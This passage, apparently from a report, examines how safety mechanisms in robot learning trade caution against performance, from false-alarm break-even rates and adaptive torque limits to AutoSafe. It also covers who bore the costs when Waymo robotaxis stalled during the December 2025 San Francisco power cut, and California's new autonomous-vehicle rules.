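In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in simulation with two large pretrained robot policies. They saved the state of the robot and its policy at regular points during each attempt. Because a simulation can be rewound, unlike a real robot, they could restart from those points and compare letting the policy continue with switching to a scripted recovery.

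They also calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting still saves time. In simplified notation,

f* = q/(1 − q) × d × S/F.

Here q is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, S is the saving from each caught failure, and F is the loss from each false alarm. In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by reaching the 220-step time limit. A detector that flagged lack of movement caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping them early saved an average of 87 steps, worth about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again on an attempt that was going well. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures, and the break-even rate was 1.01%.

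The researchers tuned the detector for a 5% false-alarm rate, but its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse overall than never intervening. A plain timer that ended every attempt at step 168 came much closer to matching never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could have a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main tests before it became worse than never intervening.

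These failures wasted time but broke nothing, so the figures apply to stalled attempts, not dangerous ones. If each failure also did damage worth one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the first detector's break-even rate would be about 11% by the same formula.

A less disruptive response also reduces the cost of false alarms. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the robot pause, let go if necessary and back away instead of resetting, the extra cost of acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13. In the two main tests, however, acting on alarms still didn't clearly cost less than never intervening.

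On real robots, researchers often have too few attempts to tell whether a failure detector is worth using. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Early stops also limited the training data, since only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure began. Stopping the robot promptly therefore makes it harder to train a detector that might take over monitoring from the operator.

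Designers accept more false alarms when missing a danger would have serious consequences, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Atari blocker. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers an arm's protective stop. Its designers chose an "impatient" alarm setting because failing to notice that the arm is leaving its safe region is a serious error. Without the monitor, the arm left that region in 83 of 180 runs with a fault. The paper acknowledges that stopping abandons the task and can interrupt normal runs.

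### What extra caution does to learning

Caution can also reduce the policy's final performance. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, using a simulated robot hand turning a pen and a simulated four-legged runner. One algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), aims to keep the expected number of failures per attempt below a limit. They trained it repeatedly with different limits, trained another algorithm with different weights on safety, and plotted total failures during training against final performance.

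As the researchers gave safety more weight, failures and final performance both fell. On the pen task, where dropping the pen counts as a failure, the hand learned not to move at all when the limit was 0.01 failures per attempt. The researchers used a limit of 0.1 for the main comparison, which permits a drop in roughly one attempt in ten.

A grid world shows how a learner can become this timid. The learner has to cross an island, and stepping into the water ends the attempt with a heavy penalty. After a few early accidents, a standard learner gave low values to every square, including safe ones far from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and rarely reached the goal. When the researchers gave it each square's distance from the water, it could tell which squares were risky and kept exploring the rest.

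Most robots have no such map, so the researchers' method learns one. After each attempt, the software works backwards through the states and labels each with the number of steps that remained before a failure. A network learns to predict, from the state, how probable each number of steps is. For a square beside the water, most of the probability falls on one step, and for a square further inland it might fall on three. The policy receives these probabilities as an extra input.

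The method lets a learner perform better with the same number of failures, or equally well with fewer. The table compares CPO's results with and without the extra input on the pen task and a driving task, averaged over five runs.

| Measure | CPO | CPO with the extra input |
|---|---|---|
| Pen: failures in training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Pen: final return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Driving: total collision cost in training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
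| Driving: final success rate | 9% | 47% |

Results varied widely between runs, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The method also needs examples of failures before it can predict them, and dropping a pen 4,797 times is practical only in simulation. Mani and colleagues add that the method misses dangers many steps away, so the start of a long one-way track towards a cliff looks safe.

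### Torque limits that rise with experience

An owner doesn't have to choose one level of caution for the whole of training. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, started a robot arm with weak motors, in effect, and let it use more torque (turning force) as its behaviour became safer. They assumed that a mistake does damage in proportion to the torque limit, and required

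u × T ≤ D_safe,

where u is the share of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety rule, T is the torque limit and D_safe is the permitted expected damage. With D_safe at 0.5, an arm that breaks the rule half the time may use 1 newton metre, and one that breaks it a fifth of the time may use 2.5.

The measured rate describes the policy before its next update, so the method adds two worst-case forecasts:

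T = D_safe/(u + Δu₁ + Δu₂)

Δu₁ accounts for the stronger movements that a higher torque limit would permit. It is the probability that the policy outputs a torque at or beyond the old limit, and the researchers assume that every such movement would be unsafe. Δu₂ accounts for the next policy update, assuming that everything the update changes becomes unsafe. With the researchers' settings, Δu₂ is about 0.13.

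If the arm breaks the rule 5% of the time and Δu₁ is 0.10, the new limit is 0.5/0.28, or about 1.8 newton metres. Without the forecasts, the limit would be 10, which the experiment's cap would reduce to 3. If the violation rate then rose to 28%, expected damage would be 0.84, above the permitted 0.5. In simulation, removing either forecast pushed damage over the permitted level. Damage also exceeded that level in some trials of the full method when the researchers measured u from small batches of attempts.

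Raising the limit cautiously takes time. The researchers let it rise by at most 5% per update, so going from the starting value of 0.1 newton metres to 3 takes at least 70 updates. At 50 seconds of movement per update, that would be nearly an hour on a real arm. They also acknowledge that learning may slow down because the policy has to adapt to each new limit.

A real two-armed robot had to swirl a full cup of almonds. Over 8.3 minutes, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the adaptive torque limit and 18.2 with no torque limit, in five repeats of each. But friction in the joints forced the researchers to start the torque limit at 1.8 newton metres, with the damage limit, D_safe, at 1.3. At that torque, the robot stays within the damage limit only if it breaks the rule less than 72% of the time. The real arm therefore lacked the simulated arm's guarantee that even a completely unsafe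 policy would start within the damage limit.

### AutoSafe's gradual handover

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (June 2026) describes AutoSafe, a system that relaxes its protection in a different way. Like CHEQ, the system in the polishing study, AutoSafe mixes the policy's action with a trusted controller's.

CHEQ set the mix according to how unsure the learner was. In AutoSafe, the controller's weight w depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 when the machine is well inside its safe region and 0 at the boundary:

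w = (exp(k(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(k) − 1)

The number k sets how late the controller steps in. The table gives the controller's share of the action for three values of k.

| Safety margin | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mixing also reduces exploration near the boundary. At a weight of 60%, the policy's random variations shrink to 40% of their normal size.

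AutoSafe learns k, between 1 and 25, along with the policy. In simulation, a cart had to balance a pole at a target up to 20 centimetres from the point where the controller would hold it. The further apart the two points were, the higher k became, because the controller was interfering with the task. AutoSafe therefore loosens protection because doing so earns more reward. That would be a poor reason if nothing else kept the machine safe, but the trusted controller still takes over completely at the boundary, whatever k is, as the bottom row of the table shows.

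The researchers also varied where that boundary lies. At a setting of 0, the controller takes full control only at the edge of the region from which it can recover, and at 1 it is always in control. The table gives averages over five simulated runs for a quadrotor and a four-legged robot.

| Boundary setting | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: violations | Four-legged robot: return | Four-legged robot: violations |
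|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

Moving the boundary from 0 to 0.5 eliminated the violations on both machines. It reduced the four-legged robot's return by 42% but raised the quadrotor's by almost half. More caution therefore doesn't always reduce performance, and an owner may have to test several settings to find out whether it will.

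The researchers then trained a policy on a physical cart-pole three times. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, ran the policy and the safety calculation 50 times a second while a workstation updated the policy. The controller's weight fell as performance improved, and the researchers report that the machine remained safe. A cart-pole has one motor and well-understood physics, so it is among the easiest machines to build a trusted controller for. The experiment didn't compare this method with another, so it doesn't show how much time the gradual handover saved.

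### What should permit loosening

A policy that does well under protection may do badly without it, so the owner needs evidence from the policy's own actions. Lin and colleagues collect this evidence by testing the robot for periods without help. The robot passes a test if it completes the task, or if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next test, and straying too far or a safety failure shortens it.

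A few successes are weak evidence that damage is rare. A robot with a 0.6% risk of damage per attempt has a better than even chance of completing 100 attempts without any. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level takes about 540 consecutive attempts without damage, or an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the policy changes. Held and colleagues avoid some of that repetition by basing their forecasts on worst-case assumptions about each update.

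Far more evidence is needed when lives are at risk. As an example of a damage limit, Held and colleagues suggest fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles for self-driving vehicles. Confirming by driving that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion miles without a major accident, more than any training run could cover.

The evidence should also cover the conditions in which the robot learns and works, according to *Physical AI*. An arm that has behaved well in an empty cell may behave differently around people, so its limits should not loosen when people come in.

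Loosening protection too early can stop learning as well as cause damage. The AutoSafe researchers tested AdaLam, an earlier method that mixes a policy with a safe controller but has no hard switch at the boundary. When they reduced the controller's share on a fixed schedule, violations became frequent, and the resulting data were so uninformative that the policy failed to learn. A fixed schedule loosens protection even if the policy has not improved. A limit like Held and colleagues' can also tighten again when the violation rate rises.

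### Expected-harm limits and absolute prohibitions

Held and colleagues' damage limit and CPO's failure limit both allow some harm, as long as the expected amount stays low enough. Mani and colleagues' driving task permits an average of one collision per drive, which would be unacceptable on a public road. An absolute prohibition requires the machine to stay within its permitted states at every step, both during and after training.

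A limit on expected harm leaves most of the risk with the people who are near the robot most often. Suppose a warehouse allows one collision for every 10,000 times someone walks past a robot. A visitor who passes once faces a 0.01% risk, while a packer who passes 200 times a day can expect a collision about every 50 working days. The robot could also stay within the limit while mostly hitting people its cameras detect poorly. The owner gets a faster robot, and the packer may not know the limit exists.

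Many algorithms of this kind satisfy the limit only once training has finished, so anyone nearby during training faces a higher risk. Held and colleagues therefore designed their method to satisfy the limit at every update.

A prohibition shifts more of the burden to the owner and the customer, who get slower work or a robot that refuses some jobs. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not reduce performance below that of the best safe policy, but real filters usually block some safe actions too.

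People near the robot are still exposed to whatever the prohibition doesn't cover. The designers may have left out a hazard or used an inaccurate model, and the calculation can fail. In the AutoSafe comparison, a filter based on control barrier functions was supposed to keep the simulated quadrotor within its limits. It averaged 877 violations per run, and the researchers found that its calculation often had no solution near the boundary.

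An owner can use both kinds of rule on the same machine. They can prohibit the arm from entering any space a person might occupy, and use the 0.6% threshold to decide when to stop it from damaging its gripper.

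## Who pays in commercial deployments

In a laboratory, the people who decide how readily to stop a robot usually also bear the consequences of the stops. A robotaxi company makes the same decision for its cars, but when one of them stops at a junction, bus passengers and ambulance crews can lose more time than the company does.

### A car that learned from takeovers

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car earned a reward for forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so its total reward grew with the distance it covered.

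With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, the expected return for a car that keeps going at a steady speed is ten times the reward for a single step. If the driver is about to take over, it is only one step's reward. Because the rewards were positive, being stopped could not increase the car's return.

Takeovers added almost no time, because the driver needed about 10 seconds to steer the car back to the middle of the lane and the computer needed about 25 seconds to update the policy anyway. In the best run, the policy learned the whole road in 11 attempts and 15 minutes. By comparison, a car that only drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres.

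The safety driver also had an undo command. If another motorist wanted to use the road, the driver ended the attempt and used the command to discard it and restore the earlier policy. The car therefore didn't learn to avoid good driving because of an unrelated interruption, unlike the warehouse robot that was interrupted when it rained.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that this reward becomes less informative as the car improves. A car that needs a takeover every 23 metres has about 44 of them per kilometre. A car that needs one every 10,000 kilometres would have to drive 440,000 kilometres to have as many. The reward could also teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, which would make a passenger's trip longer.

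Commercial robotaxis mostly don't learn while they drive. The company retrains the driving system on records from the whole fleet, then installs the new version in every car. Stopping a car therefore doesn't change the policy immediately, and the company loses very little data. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's 3,000 cars drive over four million miles a week, so an hour's stop loses about eight miles of records. The stop has larger effects on the street around the car.

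### Safety drivers, remote assistants and automatic stops

A safety driver is the most expensive form of protection per mile because the driver sits in the car, ready to take over at once. California requires one only for the first phase of testing. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before applying to offer a commercial service. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the first phase takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one driver. Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage in each phase.

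Once the driver has left, people in an office answer requests from the cars. Waymo has about 70 of these remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. They give advice when a car requests it rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can reject the advice. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including time spent waiting for requests.

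Remote assistance is far cheaper than a driver in every car. Waymo employs about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Only its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

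Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office says it asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an intervention rate for commercial driving as researchers do for a robot arm.

The third form of protection is an automatic stop. If a car loses contact with its assistants, it typically pulls over and waits in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The term refers to the risk of a collision, so a car that stops in a traffic lane may still endanger someone by blocking a fire engine's route.

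Remote advice can also be wrong. The senator's report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies had all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the reply before going. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), which reprints the company's account, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

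Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

The earlier estimate of how many robots one operator can look after assumed that the robots need help independently. During a power cut, many cars need help at once. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, about 7% above capacity, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes over two minutes to reach an assistant.

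Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours of standing still. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and Local News Matters, a local news site, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

Waymo points out that those hours include time when cars were held up by congestion or other drivers, so not all of them resulted from caution. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

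Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software had apparently not failed. He thought the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier. But suspending rides doesn't clear the cars already on the street, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. An assistant handling one car at a time might therefore free a car that still had nowhere to go.

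### Who paid for the stops

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) compiles the agency's own records. The table combines those records with Waymo's filing.

| Who paid | What the stops cost them |
|---|---|
| Waymo's passengers | Interrupted trips, and no service from 5:55 p.m. until the next day |
| Public transport passengers | Seven reported cases of a Waymo car blocking a transit vehicle, one for 41 minutes |
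| People who needed an ambulance or a fire crew | One ambulance 40 minutes late, and one fire unit blocked on its way to a fire |
| Emergency dispatchers | 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |
| Firefighters and other first responders | Moving at least four cars themselves |
| Waymo | About 64 retrievals and an evening's lost fares |

The dispatchers spent most of their calls on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The emergency line was already busy, with 3,978 calls that day compared with an average of 2,785. At the substation fire that had caused the power cut, firefighters had to move a Waymo car before more units could get in.

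These figures are incomplete. The state commission asked whether the stopped cars had passengers, and Waymo described its procedures for helping passengers but gave no number. SFMTA believes its own count is too low because staff put their work ahead of writing reports. It also admits it can't easily separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. It found 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that day and six on the previous Saturday, but the city also had far more traffic trouble of every kind on the day of the power cut.

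Under the earlier rule, the minimum risk that justifies a stop rises in proportion to C, the loss caused by stopping. Suppose a car waits ten minutes at a junction and delays 30 other people by ten minutes each. C is 10 minutes if the company counts only its own car's time and 310 minutes if it counts everyone's, so the risk needed to justify stopping is 31 times higher in the second case. A company that ignores other people's time will therefore stop its cars too readily.

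A company that ignored other road users altogether would also stop its robotaxis too rarely, because those people suffer much of the harm when a robotaxi drives on and hits someone. But a stop can itself risk injury or death if it delays an ambulance, even though it was meant to prevent such harm.

Waymo's engineers have since studied the event and made two changes. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals spike, and the company can mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The policy in *Learning to Drive in a Day* would have updated itself within half a minute, but without any information about the office queue that caused the stop.

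### What the regulators count

For years, California required companies to report disengagements, meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV dropped the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably.

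In commercial deployments, as in the laboratory, a raw count of takeovers doesn't separate those prompted by danger from those prompted by habit or caution. It can also give a company a reason to discourage precautionary takeovers if the public treats a low count as a sign of quality. But the new figure gives the public less information about how much driver time precautionary takeovers use.

The DMV also collects reports of immobilizations, but only for cars without a driver. Its definition depends on manual intervention, such as a person getting in and driving the car away. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives its answer and drives on might therefore not be reported. Nearly all the long stops during the power cut ended with the car driving on.

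The Public Utilities Commission does count such stops, once they reach two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential and later released the total voluntarily. San Francisco still doesn't have the length and location of each stop, so it can't work out how many people each one delayed or whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject the companies' claims of confidentiality.

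### Legal duties that move the cost

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Several of them transfer work from the city to the companies:

- A company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a car.
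- Local emergency officials can close an area to self-driving vehicles, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
- Remote assistants must meet standards for training and qualifications.

If Waymo had answered each of the dispatchers' 31 calls within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total. To meet that limit on a bad night, a company has to pay people who have little to do on an ordinary one. This is the same cost as paying an operator to watch a robot arm that rarely needs help, except that the law now assigns it to the company.

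Even when a company answers quickly, the car may not move. During the power cut, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling companies to avoid the area around a fire. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car blocking the street. Under the new rules someone would have answered the call, but a car stuck behind other cars can't leave when ordered to. When a firefighter uses the override to drive the car, the city still supplies some of the labour.

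According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates. Such limits could cost a company more than employing phone staff, which gives it a financial reason to avoid blocking streets. None of the measures in the DMV's announcement compensates a bus passenger for the lost 41 minutes.

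SFMTA wants the state to go further. It proposes that companies write emergency plans in proportion to the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and rehearse them with the emergency services. The companies would pay for this planning, which costs less than having firefighters move cars during a disaster.

### Learning to cool a building

The customer, rather than a bystander, pays for caution in running a cooling plant, and can see the cost on the electricity bill. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported trials at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. (This is a different Luo from the one who led the USB study.)

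Every five minutes, the learning system read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures in the plant.

The system worked as follows:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
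2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the effect on each of the 24 measurements.
3. The system discarded every combination that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally a less certain one in order to learn.

The third step is a safety filter. It keeps an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets how cautious the filter is, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 45 degrees Fahrenheit, the average prediction is 44 and σ is 0.8. If α = 1, μ + ασ is 44.8 and the action passes, but if α = 2, it is 45.6 and the filter discards the action.

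The networks' predictions differ most for settings the plant has rarely used, so the filter tends to discard those settings and they stay untested. The occasional exploration in the fourth step applies only to actions that have already passed the filter.

The old rule-based controller stayed in place as the fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the learning system handed control back when it could find no safe action. Sometimes this happened because the limits conflicted. The engineers then had to work out with the building's managers which limits were necessary. This safety work fell on both groups, and the managers had never before had to state their requirements so exactly.

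### What caution cost in data

The old controller had run the plant safely for most of a year before the trials, but its records were of little use for training the learning system. The controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings at all. Their predictions were accurate for the old controller's behaviour but gave poor guidance about what to change.

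The researchers therefore preferred data collected while the learning system was in control, but this data accumulated slowly. At one interaction every five minutes, a cooling plant produces 288 a day. A robot arm collected the 50,000 interactions needed for the USB task in two and a half hours, while a cooling plant would need about 174 days to produce that many.

In the trials, the learning system would have needed twice as long because it alternated days with the other controller. The researchers did this to make the comparison fair rather than for safety. They also left out the first two hours after each handover, about 8% of the day, so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results. Over three months, the learning system had control for about 45 days, or some 13,000 interactions.

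The learned controller used 13% less energy than the old controller in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus, with similar comfort. The old controller had been tuned before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary plant might be larger. Customers received these savings only every other day, so if energy use was otherwise equal, their bills fell by about 6.5% and 4.5% during the trial.

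Nobody knows how much more the system would have saved with looser limits. To find out, the researchers would have had to run two versions in different weather, and three months was too short for that. Savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, probably because the machines were already running near full capacity, which left the system fewer choices.

The evidence for data centres is thinner. Luo and colleagues write that their method resembles the one that controls cooling in Google's own data centres. The survey doesn't count those data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source showing that a learned controller, rather than a conventional predictive one, runs the cooling.

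### Corrections made during paid work

When a robotaxi asks for help during a paid ride, the answer can become training data. Motional, a robotaxi company, describes this process in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car that meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops and sends an assistant its proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The company can later use these reviewed plans to train the driving system for the whole fleet.

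If the assistant approves the car's plan, the car could have gone ahead without stopping, so the example can help reduce needless requests. If the assistant changes the plan, the example shows what the car should have done. Copying the assistant's answers without checking them would be risky, because the wrong advice about the school bus could then have spread from one car to all of them.

Motional offers one figure as evidence of progress: about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% do now. That could reflect a great improvement, or other kinds of requests could have become more common. If there were once 90 obstacle requests and 10 others, a 6% share could mean that obstacle requests fell to fewer than one while the others stayed at 10, or that obstacle requests stayed at 90 while the others rose to 1,410. Telling these cases apart requires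 the number of requests per mile, which the companies won't disclose.

The company pays for the assistants' labour. Motional trains each assistant for about 60 days. At May Mobility, which also runs self-driving vehicles, an assistant's shift of eight and a quarter hours includes 80 minutes of breaks to prevent fatigue, so keeping one seat occupied takes about 1.2 people.

Passengers and other road users wait while the car stands still, and the company keeps the record of what happened. A good correction can later save many times as much time as they lost. If one correction saves each of 3,000 cars a two-minute stop, it saves 100 hours of car time. Most of that benefit goes to the company and its later passengers, and none goes to the people who were stuck behind the first car.

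In the cooling trials, the building's owner gave up some savings, but the data improved that same building's controller while the trial was still running. In San Francisco, by contrast, the firefighters who moved Waymo's cars helped the company learn where its service fails, and the city is still asking for the records.
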